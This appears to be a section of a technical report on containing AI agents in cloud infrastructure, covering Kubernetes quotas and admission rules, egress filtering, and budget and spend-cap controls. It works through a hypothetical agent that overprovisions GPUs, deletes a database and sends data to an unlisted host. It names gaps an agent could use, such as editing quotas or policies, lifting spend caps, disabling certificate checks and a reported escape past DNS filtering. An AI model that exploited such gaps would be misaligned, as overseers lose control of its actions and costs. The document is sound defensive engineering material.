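Suppose `gpu-batch` has a quota of 16 CPUs and 2 GPUs. Its LimitRange allows at most 8 CPUs per container and gives a container 2 CPUs if its manifest states no number. Six pods with one container each arrive in this order, and none finishes in the meantime:

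| Pod | CPUs requested | GPUs requested | Total if admitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 6 CPUs, 1 GPU | Admitted |
| B | 6 | 1 | 12 CPUs, 2 GPUs | Admitted |
| C | 2 | 1 | 14 CPUs, 3 GPUs | Refused by the GPU quota |
| D | Not stated, so 2 | 0 | 14 CPUs, 2 GPUs | Admitted |
| E | 12 | 0 | Not relevant | Refused by the LimitRange |
| F | 4 | 0 | 18 CPUs, 2 GPUs | Refused by the CPU quota |

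If the agent instead submits a Job with eight parallel pods that need one GPU each, the first two start and the API server rejects the other six. The Job controller retries later, so the remaining work can proceed as GPUs become free. The Job takes longer but never uses more than two GPUs at once.

The quota counts the resources pods request, not machines. Many clusters add machines automatically when pods are waiting for space. In those clusters, the quota also prevents surplus GPU machines, because a refused pod never waits for space. The quota has no effect if the agent creates eight machines through the cloud API, where only the provider's service quotas apply.

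A quota covers one namespace, so an agent that can create namespaces could spread its pods over several new ones, which have no quota unless other software adds one. The agent also shouldn't have permission to edit quotas. Lowering a quota doesn't remove pods that are already running, so a namespace can stay above a new limit until enough of them finish.

### Cloud resources as cluster objects

Crossplane, an open-source tool, lets a cluster manage databases, buckets and other cloud resources as Kubernetes objects. AWS, Google and Microsoft offer similar tools for their clouds. Each adds new object types to the cluster, together with controllers that turn those objects into cloud resources.

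To get a storage bucket, the agent submits a manifest describing it. The API server runs its usual checks and stores the object. A controller then finds the new object and uses its own credential to call the cloud API and create the bucket. The controller keeps comparing the object with the real bucket and corrects differences, much as reapplying Terraform code corrects drift.

Because the request for the bucket is now a request to the cluster, admission rules can govern it. A rule could refuse any bucket object whose settings allow public access. Suppose a platform team has also defined a type called `Database` in an API group named `platform.example.org`. These lines in a policy would let only members of one group delete such objects:

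```yaml
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - resources: ["databases"]
      operations: ["DELETE"]
      apiGroups: ["platform.example.org"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
  validations:
  - expression: "'database-admins' in request.userInfo.groups"
    message: "Ask a database administrator to delete this"
```

When the agent tries to delete the old database's object, the API server rejects the request because the agent isn't in the group. The rule also protects the object if someone deletes the whole namespace. Kubernetes then tries to delete the objects inside it under a system identity, which isn't in the group either, so the database object remains and the namespace stays partly deleted until an administrator resolves the problem.

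If GPU machines have their own object type, a ResourceQuota can limit the `gpu-batch` namespace to two of them. That would prevent the agent from mistakenly creating eight, which an SCP can't do.

An agent that also has a cloud credential could still delete the database directly, and the controller might then find it missing and create an empty replacement. The agent should therefore have access to the cluster objects but no cloud credential that can change the same resources.

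The controller's credential usually has broad permissions because it serves many teams, and anyone allowed to create the right objects can use it indirectly. An SCP that denies database deletion can also cover the controller's role, so it remains useful as a second barrier.

Crossplane can also turn one simple object into several detailed ones, just as a Job turns into pods. A rule on the simple type can check only the fields that type contains. A rule on the detailed type also covers detailed objects that someone creates directly, although the agent may learn of a refusal later.

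### Requests and objects that admission does not check

Admission rules don't apply in a second cluster unless somebody installs them there, and they don't cover programs that someone starts directly on a machine. They also don't show what a container will do once it runs. The job in the running example could pass every admission rule and still send data to an unlisted host. Kubernetes network policies, which restrict the connections of running containers, can block that traffic.

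A new rule doesn't affect existing objects by itself. KEP-5793 notes that running workloads continue unchanged, because admission applies only to API requests. If the agent created its privileged container on Monday and an administrator added the rule on Tuesday, the container keeps running.

When that container's machine later fails or needs maintenance, the controller requests a replacement pod, and the API server rejects it because of the rule. A workload could stop weeks after the rule took effect, when nobody connects the two events. Teams should find existing violations before they enforce a rule. Gatekeeper and Kyverno can scan stored objects and report those that break their policies, but somebody has to fix or remove those objects.

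### Protecting the rules themselves

Admission policies and webhook settings are normally cluster objects, so anyone with enough permission, including an agent, can edit or delete them. Ordinary admission rules can't prevent this. The API server doesn't apply them to admission settings, because a faulty rule could otherwise block its own repair (Kubernetes, 2026, on version 1.36).

When a cluster starts, the API server may also accept requests before anyone has created the policies or before it has loaded them. This gap can last a while when operators restore a cluster from a backup.

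Kubernetes introduced a remedy as an experimental feature in version 1.36 and moved it to beta in version 1.37, released on 26 August (Kubernetes, 2026). Administrators can store policies as files on the control-plane machine's disk. The API server loads them before it serves any requests, and nobody can change them through the API. If a file is invalid at startup, the server doesn't start. If someone introduces an error later, the server keeps using the last valid version.

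Policies on disk can also protect the policies in the cluster. The maintainers' example blocks changes to any admission object with the label `platform.example.com/protected: "true"`. The version in their blog post covers four types of object. The version in Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* is the better one to copy because it also covers the built-in policies that modify objects, and those policies' bindings, for a total of six types. Neither version protects an object that lacks the label.

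According to the blog post, administrators can now "guarantee" that nobody, not even a cluster administrator, removes the baseline policies. This is true of changes made through the API, but someone who can write to the control-plane machine's disk can still change the policy files. The rule against host privileges is therefore a good candidate for storage on disk, since a container with those privileges on that machine might be able to reach the files.

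Protecting a policy object also leaves other settings open:

- A webhook's configuration can be intact while the program behind it has stopped, and with `Ignore` its check then disappears.
- A policy's parameters are in a separate object, which the example doesn't cover.
- PodSecurity depends on namespace labels, so anyone who can edit those labels can lower the standard.

An agent's role should have no permission to change any of these, or to create or edit roles that do.

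Policies loaded from disk can't use parameters from the cluster, and webhooks loaded from disk need a fixed URL because the cluster's internal network may not be ready. Each API server loads its own files, so a cluster with three servers needs three matching copies. A metric shows a hash of each server's configuration, so operators can find a copy that differs.

Version 1.37 turns the feature on by default, but it does nothing until operators supply the files. Supplying them requires access to the control-plane machine and its startup settings. Customers of hosted Kubernetes services generally don't have that access, so they depend on the provider to offer the feature. There is little experience with it yet, and the maintainers want feedback from at least two production users before they declare it stable.

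The proposal also describes a change in version 1.37 that, by default, stops webhooks from receiving six types of request that Kubernetes uses to check identities and permissions. A faulty webhook that intercepted these requests could lock everyone out of the cluster. The API server warns about webhook configurations that explicitly name the affected types, but not about those that use a wildcard. A team that uses a wildcard could stop checking these requests without noticing, so it should review its webhooks before upgrading. Operators can restore the old behaviour for now, but the maintainers plan to remove that option.

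For version 1.38, the maintainers plan to let operators choose whether mutating webhooks stored on disk run before, after or among the others. Running them last lets a platform team correct changes that other webhooks made. As of late November 2026, Kubernetes' *Posts in 2026* (2026) listed only a preview of that version.

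## Inspection of outbound network traffic

Egress inspection checks outbound network traffic and blocks whatever the rules don't permit. In the running example, it has to refuse the job's connection to the unlisted host once the job has started.

### The agent's environment and its workloads

Outbound traffic comes from both the environment in which the agent runs and the workloads it has created. The agent needs to reach its language model and its tools. A workload such as a batch job needs to reach its storage bucket and perhaps a package repository, but not a language model. If the agent and the batch job shared one list of approved destinations, each could reach destinations that only the other needs.

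*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for running agents on Kubernetes that denies all network connections by default. An agent can reach only the cluster's DNS service, the gateway to its tools and a short list of outside hostnames, typically just the model's address. It has no route to the Kubernetes API server, so its changes to the cluster have to go through the gateway. The sandboxes in which agents run code usually get no outside access. Restricting routes also helps with the shell problem from the section on policy engines, because an agent can't call the cloud API directly if its network has no route there.

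Different agents also need different lists. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which research and development agents can reach Anthropic's model, GitHub and a task tracker, while operations agents can reach the model, Slack and Telegram. Security audit agents can also reach Google Cloud's metadata endpoint, an internal address where a program can get the credential of the machine it runs on. The test environment in *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, always blocks such addresses, which is the safer default. Its fixed list of 205 domains may suit a benchmark with varied tasks but is far longer than a batch job needs.

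On Bedrock AgentCore, a customer can connect the agent's environment to its own private network and filter the traffic there. Aviatrix, which sells cloud network security, warns that a developer can also create an environment outside that network, where none of the customer's network controls apply. The customer therefore has to check both which network the agent runs in and what the firewall allows.

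### One connection, step by step

Suppose the job opens an encrypted connection to `uploads.example.net`. Like most web traffic, it uses TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS.

1. Name lookup: the job asks a DNS resolver to translate the name into a network address. An inspector at the resolver can read the name, but not the data that the job will send later.
2. Connection: the job connects to the address. An inspector can read the address and port, but many unrelated sites may share one address.
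3. Handshake: while setting up the encryption, the job normally states the server's name in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). An inspector can read this field unless a newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides it.
4. Request: the job sends the web path, the headers and the data itself. An inspector can read these only if it decrypts the connection.

A proxy (a server that forwards traffic for others) decrypts the connection by setting up one encrypted connection with the job and another with the destination. It presents the job with a certificate it generated for the destination's name. This works only if the job trusts the proxy's certificate authority, the issuer that signs the certificate (InfoQ, 2025).

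A proxy can also check a connection earlier than a firewall on the route can. With AWS's Network Firewall Proxy, the job first sends the proxy the name of the domain it is trying to reach. According to AWS's *How does Network Firewall Proxy work?*, the proxy checks that name before making any DNS query, then checks the address and the request, and finally the response. A denial at any stage ends the connection, even if earlier stages approved it. With decryption turned on, the proxy can also block HTTP POST requests, so a job could download packages from a site but not upload data to it by POST. AWS still labels the proxy a public preview, and it supports only HTTP/1.1.

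### DNS filters, firewalls, network policies and proxies

| Control | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| DNS filter | The requested name | Connections that need no lookup, and lookups through other resolvers |
| Kubernetes network policy | Addresses, ports, pods and namespaces | Outside domain names and the content of requests |
| Network firewall | Addresses, ports and the stated server name, plus content if it decrypts | Lookups that the cloud provider's own resolver makes |
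| Decrypting proxy | The name, the address, the request and the response | Traffic that doesn't go through the proxy |

A DNS filter and a network firewall cover different parts of the connection. AWS's *Using DNS Firewall to filter outbound DNS traffic* says that AWS's network firewall cannot inspect queries made by AWS's resolver. This matters because a DNS lookup can carry data out even if no connection follows. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) covers OpenAI's September 2026 report that an agent in a training run got past DNS filtering. OpenAI then added blocking at two independent layers, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

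AWS's DNS filter can use a list of forbidden names or a list of approved ones. If a query matches no rule, the filter answers it normally, so a list of approved names also needs a final rule that blocks everything else. AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works* says the resolver fails closed by default when the filter doesn't respond. But the set-up steps on the same page present this as a setting the operator has to turn on, so it is worth checking.

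Kubernetes allows all outbound connections until somebody restricts them. An administrator can create a network policy that selects every pod in a namespace but lists no permitted destinations, which blocks ordinary outbound traffic. It also blocks DNS, so the job needs a further rule for lookups. Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, in its edition for version 1.35, describes several limits that affect agents:

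- The cluster's network plug-in has to support network policies. Otherwise the API server accepts the policy, but it has no effect.
- Policies can only add permitted connections, and no policy can override another with a denial. An agent that can create network policies could therefore open a new destination for its own job.
- The standard policies can't log the connections they block.
- Most plug-ins ignore pods that share their node's network. The admission rule against host privileges, which also bans shared networking, therefore protects the network policy too.

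Standard network policies also identify outside services by IP address, but cloud services often change their addresses. *Caging the Agents* reports that its operators therefore had to either update the rules periodically or use software that follows DNS changes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes address rules as insufficient for this reason and uses Cilium, a network plug-in whose policies can contain domain names.

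A proxy has a different weakness, since it can't inspect traffic that isn't sent to it. AWS's *Pre-requisites* notes that operators have to configure workloads to send their traffic to its proxy, and an agent may omit this setting from a container it builds. Another rule should therefore block any connection that doesn't use the proxy. *Permission Denied* does this with a firewall rule on the agent's user account, which also covers any programs the agent starts.

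### The unlisted host and the allow-list

For the running example, suppose the batch job may contact `packages.example.com` and its own storage bucket. The bucket has a private connection, so the firewall's list contains only the package site:

```json
{
  "RulesSourceList": {
    "Targets": ["packages.example.com"],
    "TargetTypes": ["TLS_SNI", "HTTP_HOST", "AWS_ROUTE_53_RESOLVED_DOMAIN"],
    "GeneratedRulesType": "ALLOWLIST"
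  }
}
```

The first two target types tell AWS Network Firewall to check the server name in encrypted and unencrypted web traffic against the approved domain. But the job supplies that name itself and could give a false one. The third type also checks that AWS's resolver returned the connection's address for the approved domain. A DNS filter on the job's network must allow the bucket's name as well as the approved domain, because the job has to look up the bucket before it can use the private connection. A final rule blocks all other names.

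| What the job tries | DNS filter | Network firewall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from `packages.example.com` | Answers | Allows | The download works |
| Look up `uploads.example.net` | Refuses | Sees no connection | No data leaves |
| Connect to the unlisted host without a lookup | Sees no query | Drops the connection | No data leaves |
| Upload data to `packages.example.com` | Answers | Allows | The data leaves if the site accepts it |

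A firewall with an allow-list blocks unlisted hosts only if the operator has configured it correctly. AWS's *How do I configure my Network Firewall rules* says that an allow-list drops all other requests, but *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall* adds that this happens only when the firewall uses its default order for evaluating rules. If the operator has chosen strict order, another rule must block the unlisted traffic. The list also covers only web traffic, so other protocols need their own rules.

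Many companies send traffic from all their networks through one central firewall. By default, AWS applies a domain list only to addresses in the firewall's own network. If the cluster is in a different network and nobody adds its address range, the list doesn't apply to the job's traffic, even though that traffic passes through the firewall.

When the controls block a job's connection to an unlisted host, the job fails or keeps retrying, and the developer may ask the agent to repair it. The easiest repair is to add the host to the allowlist. The agent should be able to request that change but not make it, and the reviewer needs to know what data the job would send.

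### Private endpoints and organisation limits

The job reaches its bucket through a private endpoint, which connects a customer's network to a cloud service without using the internet. The endpoint doesn't restrict whose buckets the job can use. Other AWS customers' buckets are part of the same service, so a job with the wrong bucket name could copy its results to another customer's account.

An endpoint policy can prevent this by allowing only buckets that belong to the organisation:

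```json
{
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "s3:*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-example"}}
  }]
}
```

AWS adds the organisation's ID to the request based on who owns the bucket, so the job can't choose it. The job's own permissions still apply, because the endpoint policy only narrows them. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* sets the same limit by denying access to all other buckets. A request passes only if the endpoint policy also allows it, so copying only that denial would block every request. Some AWS services keep files in buckets that AWS owns, and jobs that use those services may need exceptions.

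An endpoint policy governs only traffic through its endpoint. If the firewall also allows every name under `amazonaws.com`, an agent may be able to reach a bucket outside the organisation over the internet. AWS recommends approving the specific names that an agent needs instead of broad categories. Endpoint policies and organisation-wide limits on identities and resources together form what AWS calls a data perimeter.

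Outbound inspection doesn't prevent data loss if the agent has also made the bucket public, because an outsider can then download the contents directly from AWS without going through the organisation's outbound firewall.

### Harmful traffic to permitted destinations

The agent's command to delete the old database goes to the same AWS service as harmless requests to list databases, so a firewall that allows one will normally allow the other. An endpoint rule that limits requests to the organisation's own resources doesn't block the deletion either, since the organisation owns the database. The request for eight GPU machines gets through for the same reason.

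*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of research on containing coding agents, explains that network controls are useful because most of an agent's changes to the outside world eventually need an outbound request. This is a good reason to inspect outbound requests, but the inspection still has to distinguish useful requests from harmful ones. An endpoint policy can forbid specific operations, such as deletion, though limiting the role's permissions forbids them on every network path.

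Permitted services can also carry forbidden data. *Caging the Agents* says that its network rules prevent agents from reaching arbitrary webhooks, web addresses that accept messages from programs. Yet its allowlist for operations agents includes `hooks.slack.com`, which receives such messages for many companies. A domain rule can't distinguish the organisation's Slack workspace from anyone else's. Aviatrix similarly points out that one path on an approved download site can contain harmful code while the rest of the site is safe.

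Traffic to the model is the hardest to control. An agent that reads customer records to answer a question normally sends them to the model, so if an outside company runs the model, the records leave the organisation over an approved connection. Blocking that connection would stop the agent from working, but the organisation can keep the records from leaving by limiting what the agent can read or by running the model in-house.

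### What decryption adds and what it costs

Decrypting traffic allows more precise rules. AWS's *URL and Domain Category Filtering* distinguishes rules that evaluate a complete web address from those that use only the domain. A rule for complete addresses could allow one folder on a code-hosting site and refuse another. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, recommends checking outbound text for sensitive data. Such checks can recognise a card number fairly easily by its format, but an unreleased business plan has no known format to match, and data that the job has already encrypted stays unreadable.

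An inspector that decrypts outbound traffic has access to the data it is meant to protect. In its announcement of outbound decryption, AWS (2023) gives the example of a bank that checks its traffic for card and account numbers. Anyone who controls the inspector or can read logs of the decrypted requests may be able to see those numbers. The traffic may also contain passwords and access tokens. The organisation therefore has to restrict access to the inspector, keep sensitive content out of its logs and protect the signing key that lets it impersonate other sites.

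Decryption also breaks some connections. According to AWS's *Considerations when working with TLS inspection configurations*, turning it on interrupts existing connections within its scope. The firewall can't decrypt QUIC, a newer protocol that many web services use, so operators need a separate rule to block it. If Encrypted Client Hello hides the server name, the firewall closes the connection. Operators can exempt such traffic from decryption, but then they can't read it.

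A container that doesn't trust the inspector's certificate authority will report a certificate error. An agent asked to fix the error might turn off certificate checks in the program, which removes the error but leaves the program unable to detect an impostor. Platform teams can avoid this by supplying base images that already contain the authority's certificate.

Full decryption makes the most sense for the few workloads that handle sensitive data and also need outside services that accept uploads. For the batch job, a short list of allowed destinations and a private endpoint prevent the mistake in the example, with no need to decrypt its traffic.

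### Runtime security products

Runtime security products watch running agents or workloads for patterns that a list of destinations can't capture. Amazon GuardDuty, for example, raises an alert when a machine appears to be sending data out through DNS. It can also link related events, such as a change that opens access to a storage bucket and a large download soon afterwards. An alert can trigger a program that blocks the destination at the firewall, but some data may have left by then. AWS's post doesn't give detection or false-alarm rates.

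Other systems compare an agent's actions with its past behaviour. The *Balkanization* survey describes Agent-Sentry, a research system that learns normal sequences of actions and flags departures from them. It combines a classifier, fixed rules for sensitive values and a language model that reviews unclear cases. It reportedly stopped 94.3% of successful prompt injections on two benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs continue. Interrupting about one harmless run in 20 could be a nuisance for a team whose agents run all day. Such a system might flag the agent in the running example for sending results to a new host, but these figures don't show how often it would, because the benchmarks test attacks and that agent makes an honest mistake.

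Commercial claims have even less support. Aviatrix says in a sales document that a manipulated agent sending out confidential data "faces no network-layer barrier", but this isn't true in an environment with a working allow-list. Its points about approved sites and about agents outside the customer's network follow from how the systems work, so they hold whether or not its product works. An independent test is needed to show how often the product stops harmful traffic.

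Neither the AWS and Aviatrix material nor the survey's account of Agent-Sentry includes an independent test of that kind. The survey placed only one paper in its category for network egress control, so there is little published research to help a team choose between products. The case for an allow-list rests mostly on how it works, because a team can confirm that its firewall blocks an unlisted host but can't easily confirm that a monitor will detect a new kind of mistake.

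## Budgets, quotas and spending limits

Neither network rules nor permission limits stop the agent in the running example from starting eight GPU machines when the developer wanted two. If each machine costs $40 an hour, the developer would pay $320 an hour instead of $80, and the mistake gets more expensive the longer the machines run.

Cloud providers normally calculate charges only after the usage has happened, so a budget acts late. A quota acts sooner, but it limits the number of machines or processors instead of the money spent.

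### From usage to an alert

The cost of a running machine reaches a budget in several steps:

1. The service measures the usage, for example one machine running for one hour.
2. The billing system collects the measurements and applies prices to them, which produces a billing record.
3. The budget adds up the records for the period and compares the total with a threshold.
4. If the total has passed the threshold, the budget sends an alert to a person or a program.
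5. The person or program acts, for example by stopping the machines.

Most of the unavoidable delay comes before the alert. AWS updates its budgets up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass a threshold before the alert goes out. The billing data behind the budgets may be even older, since AWS promises only one refresh a day.

Azure budget alerts can take longer. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets says that cost data typically arrives within 8 to 24 hours, Azure compares it with budgets every 24 hours, and an email normally follows within an hour. A charge that just misses one comparison waits for the next, so the email could arrive about two days after the charge. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that actual costs typically appear within a day but sometimes take longer. Google has a faster estimate for some services.

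All three providers also offer forecast-based alerts, which can arrive before the money is spent. AWS needs about five weeks of usage to make a forecast, so a new test account gets no such alerts at first. A forecast based on past usage also can't predict that an agent will start eight machines tonight.

### How much an agent can spend in the meantime

The delay sets a limit on the overspending:

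spending after the threshold is crossed ≤ *r* × (*L* + *a*)

Here *r* is the maximum hourly cost, *L* is the billing delay in hours and *a* is the time it takes to act once the budget has registered the spending. The table applies the formula to the GPU machines.

| Machines | Maximum hourly cost | Total delay of 12 hours | Total delay of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | $320 | $3,840 | $7,680 |
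| Two | $80 | $960 | $1,920 |

A quota of two machines cuts the possible overspending by three quarters without making the billing system any faster.

The formula also helps a team choose a threshold. A team that can afford $10,000 a month and expects a 24-hour delay should subtract the possible overspending from the $10,000. With a quota of two machines, the threshold can be $8,080. Without the quota, eight machines would require a threshold of $2,320, which they would reach in just over seven hours.

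The bound's accuracy depends on its inputs. If nothing limits the number of machines, the agent can start more during the delay, and *r* has no known maximum. If the action needs a person's approval, *a* includes the time until that person sees the request, which could be a weekend. The formula doesn't fit one-off purchases, because a single call that buys a year's reserved capacity can commit the organisation to the full cost immediately.

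### AWS budget actions

A budget action is a response, such as removing permissions, that is triggered when recorded or forecast spending passes a threshold. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* describes three kinds, which attach an IAM policy to a user, group or role, attach a service control policy (SCP) to an account, or target specific virtual machines or databases. Operators choose whether the action runs automatically or waits for approval. AWS Budgets needs a role with the permissions to carry out the action.

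Attaching a policy and stopping machines have very different effects on the bill. Suppose the agent starts its eight machines at 6 pm on Friday, and the budget's threshold is $2,000. Spending passes the threshold at 12:15 am on Saturday. With a total delay of 12 hours, the action runs at 12:15 pm, by which time the machines have cost $5,840.

If the action stops the machines, their hourly charges end. If it instead attaches a policy that denies the creation of machines, the agent can't start a ninth, but the first eight keep running and have cost $20,160 by the time a colleague finds them at 9 am on Monday. The budget page would still show that the action had succeeded.

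A stop action applies only to machines selected during set-up, so it can't stop machines that the agent creates later. To stop those, the budget has to alert a program that looks up what is running and selects what to stop. AWS publishes such a tool, Budget Controls for AWS, which sends an email at 80% of the budget and starts a workflow at 90%. The first version, in September 2024, handled only virtual machines. AWS later added Aurora databases, SageMaker notebooks and domains, and OpenSearch clusters.

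If a stopped machine belongs to an Auto Scaling group, which keeps a set number of machines running, AWS restarts or replaces it. AWS therefore advises adding a second action that removes permissions from the role the group uses. This matters in the running example because Kubernetes nodes on AWS often belong to such groups.

In an organisation with several accounts, a budget in the management account can attach an SCP to another account but can't stop machines there. Stopping the GPU machines requires a budget action in the account that runs them, or a program with access to that account.

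IAM and SCP actions reset at the start of each budget period, according to AWS (2020). An agent that AWS blocked on 28 March could start machines again on 1 April, even if nobody had looked into the cause.

Another design removes people's access to sandbox accounts when spending passes a threshold. AWS calls this a circuit breaker, and administrators can restore access after reviewing the spending. This design suits an agent that works through a developer's login, but an agent with its own role would keep its access. In either case, machines already running would keep running.

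### Charges that continue after a shutdown

Stopping a virtual machine ends the charge for its processors but not for its disks, which still hold data. A stopped database also still incurs storage charges. AWS automatically restarts a stopped database after seven days, so a team that forgets about it will start paying to run it again.

Charges can also continue after deletion. In *You Deleted Everything and AWS Is Still Charging You*, Jonathan Vogel, a developer advocate, recalls getting an unexpected bill after deleting a database and several machines. He says the usual leftovers are the final snapshot AWS offers to take when someone deletes a database, disks that outlive their machines, and fixed public addresses that cost a few dollars a month when nothing uses them. An agent that deletes its eight machines and reports that the clean-up is complete could leave the disks and addresses behind.

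These amounts are usually small next to $320 an hour. They matter mainly because a team may assume "stopped" means "free", and because deleting disks and snapshots to save the last few dollars can destroy data.

### Limits that stop a project or service

AWS and Google have both recently introduced limits meant to stop spending automatically. On 16 September 2026, AWS announced monthly spend limits for projects, which are single AWS accounts with some settings for sharing them. Help Net Security's *AWS’s new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) reports that AWS is introducing the feature gradually and only for new customers. An established company therefore can't count on it yet.

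When a project reaches its limit, AWS stops all its resources and preserves the data. The owner has to raise the limit to reactivate the project, and may need to restart some resources by hand. The minimum limit is $20 or AWS's conservative estimate of likely spending, whichever is higher. AWS says that costs stay within the limit. Its reactivation rules refer to usage "that was not charged", which suggests that AWS does not bill some of the usage above the limit, at least until the owner raises the limit.

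Owners can turn on gentler controls that act earlier. About seven days before the project would reach its limit, AWS can block new resources. At five days it can pause idle resources, and at four days it can pause the most expensive ones. These controls work best when spending rises steadily, because they depend on days of lead time. Eight new GPU machines could use up a small limit within hours.

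Pausing a resource can also mean deleting it. AWS pauses an expensive virtual machine by saving its disks as snapshots and terminating the machine. It pauses reserved model capacity on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, by deleting the capacity and the weights of any custom model, which the customer must then retrain. If AWS pauses a whole project and nobody acts within 90 days, it permanently deletes the project's data. A spending limit on a forgotten test project could therefore lead AWS to delete the old database that the SCP had protected from the agent.

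Each Google spend cap applies to one service in one project, and only four services are eligible: the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Ordinary virtual machines aren't eligible, so a spend cap would not stop an agent from running eight GPU machines. When an eligible service reaches its cap, Google blocks new usage but lets current requests finish and leaves persistent resources running.

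Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says that caps for AI services take effect within minutes. This is Google's own claim about a public preview, but it is plausible because Google triggers these caps with list-price estimates instead of waiting for final bills. According to the documentation, enforcement isn't instant, caps for some services still depend on the slower billing data, and customers pay for any overshoot. Google recommends setting the cap slightly below the real limit.

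Someone with the right permission can lift a Google cap, and it then won't trigger again that month unless someone raises the amount. An agent asked to fix an application that the cap has blocked might decide to lift the cap. The agent's role should therefore not include permission to configure caps or budgets.

An operator can shut down every service in a Google Cloud project, including free ones, with a program that disables billing when a budget alert arrives. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* says that this doesn't guarantee that spending stays within the budget, because the alert arrives after a delay. The page's Python sample also starts in simulation mode, so until a team changes that setting, it only logs that it would have disabled billing.

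Azure budgets don't stop anything themselves. They can call an "action group", which can start a program that shuts down resources, but the customer has to supply the program. Azure's separate spending limit applies to subscriptions that come with credit, such as free trials, but not to ordinary pay-as-you-go subscriptions.

| Feature | What it stops | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AWS budget action | New requests, or machines selected in advance | Acts hours late, and each kind of action leaves something running |
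| AWS spend limit | All resources in a project | In limited release, for new customers |
| Google spend cap | New usage of one eligible service | Doesn't cover ordinary virtual machines |
| Disabling billing on Google Cloud | Every service in a project | Causes a complete outage and still follows a delayed alert |
| Azure budget | Nothing without a program that the customer supplies | The alert may take about two days |

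Programmer Simon Willison wants hard spending limits to be the default. In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026), he argues that coding agents make it much easier to start services that cost money, and that a warning email at midnight doesn't help someone who is asleep. A cap could take down a working application, but Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, and he would let the rest opt out.

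He offers no survey to support that expectation. The argument is still convincing for a test account, because an outage there does little harm. In production, an hour offline can cost more than the excess usage, and spending may rise because there are more customers. AWS describes its spend limits as designed for experiments, learning and sandboxes, and suitable for production only where a brief pause is acceptable.

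### Limits that act before the bill arrives

Other controls don't need billing data. Philogene (2026), in *Which Platforms Enforce Policy Guardrails When AI Agents Provision Cloud Infrastructure?*, recommends checking costs before provisioning, capping what an agent can request and removing idle resources, with cloud budgets as a backstop. Philogene runs Qovery, which sells a platform with some of these features, and he doesn't measure how much money these controls save. However, the differences in speed between controls come from where each one acts, not from his product.

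| Control | What it bounds | When it acts | Where it fails alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost estimate on a plan | Expected cost of the proposed resources | Before the apply | Misses charges that depend on use |
| Size catalogue | Price of each machine | At the request | Doesn't limit how many |
| Cloud service quota | Units in use at one time | At the request | Doesn't limit money or duration |
| Expiry time | How long a resource exists | At the set time | Can interrupt work, and the agent may start again |
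| Automatic shutdown | Time spent idle or outside working hours | Minutes to days, depending on the rule | Can mistake useful work for idleness |
| Budget action | Recorded or forecast spending | Hours to days after the usage | Acts after the spending |

Cost-estimation software looks up the price of each resource proposed in the Terraform plan, and a policy can then fail the run if the total is too high. Estimates usually assume that a machine runs for a whole month, or about 730 hours, so the agent's eight machines would cost $233,600 and the developer's two would cost $58,400. If the batch job takes ten hours, the two machines actually cost $800. A limit of $10,000 a month would therefore block the correct request as well as the mistaken one. For short jobs, it makes more sense to limit the hourly cost. The two machines cost $80 an hour and the eight cost $320, so a limit between those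 amounts would block only the mistaken request.

The plan also can't show how much people or programs will use a resource. A plan may include a function that costs almost nothing until a faulty loop calls it millions of times, or a bucket whose largest cost will be outgoing data. Direct API calls bypass the estimate.

A size catalogue is a list of approved machine types and sizes. If the list excludes the most expensive GPUs, the agent can't start one by mistake, provided it has to use the catalogue or a service control policy (SCP) blocks unlisted types. But the catalogue doesn't limit how many machines the agent starts, so if it includes a $40 machine, the agent can start eight of them.

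The provider enforces a service quota on every request, whichever tool the agent uses, so it can refuse the six surplus machines before they cost anything. AWS counts most virtual machine quotas in virtual processors rather than machines, separately for each region and group of machine types. If each GPU machine has 96 virtual processors, a quota of 192 allows two of them, or a larger number of smaller machines from the same group. An agent could start two more in another region unless that region also has a low quota or an SCP forbids it. The agent also shouldn't have permission to request a higher quota.

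Quotas limit the rate of spending but not the total. Two machines can stay within their quota all month and still cost $58,400. KodeKloud, a training company, similarly says that quotas on AI model requests take effect immediately but can't cap a month's spending.

An expiry time supplies the missing limit on duration. If a quota allows *n* machines, each costs at most *p* an hour and a program deletes them after *T* hours, then

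cost of one environment ≤ *n* × *p* × *T*

Two machines at $40 an hour each, with a limit of ten hours, cost at most $800, and calculating this bound requires no billing data. The bound applies to a single environment, so monthly spending could exceed it if the agent creates a new environment after the first one expires. The expiry program has to run outside the agent's control, and the pipeline should set the expiry time, because an agent could omit the expiry label or choose a date next year.

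Automatic shutdown is based on activity or working hours instead of age. Its value depends on how soon a machine counts as idle. AWS's spend-limit controls require 14 days of low activity before a virtual machine counts as idle. Eight forgotten GPU machines would cost $107,520 in that time, though the spend limit itself should take effect long before then. A shorter idle period saves more money but shuts down more machines that are still in use. For example, a job that spends an hour loading data before it uses the GPUs might look idle.

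Stopping a job can also waste the money already spent on it. If the batch job is nine hours into a ten-hour run and hasn't saved its progress, the two machines have already cost $720, and the developer has to pay that again to get a result. Jobs that save their progress regularly lose much less. Expiry rules should delete machines but keep databases and buckets unless someone has confirmed that the data is disposable.

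The agent needs to receive the reason whenever a control refuses or stops something. Philogene suggests passing the budget signal back to the agent so that it stops instead of retrying, and limiting how often it can call provisioning tools.

### Spending on models

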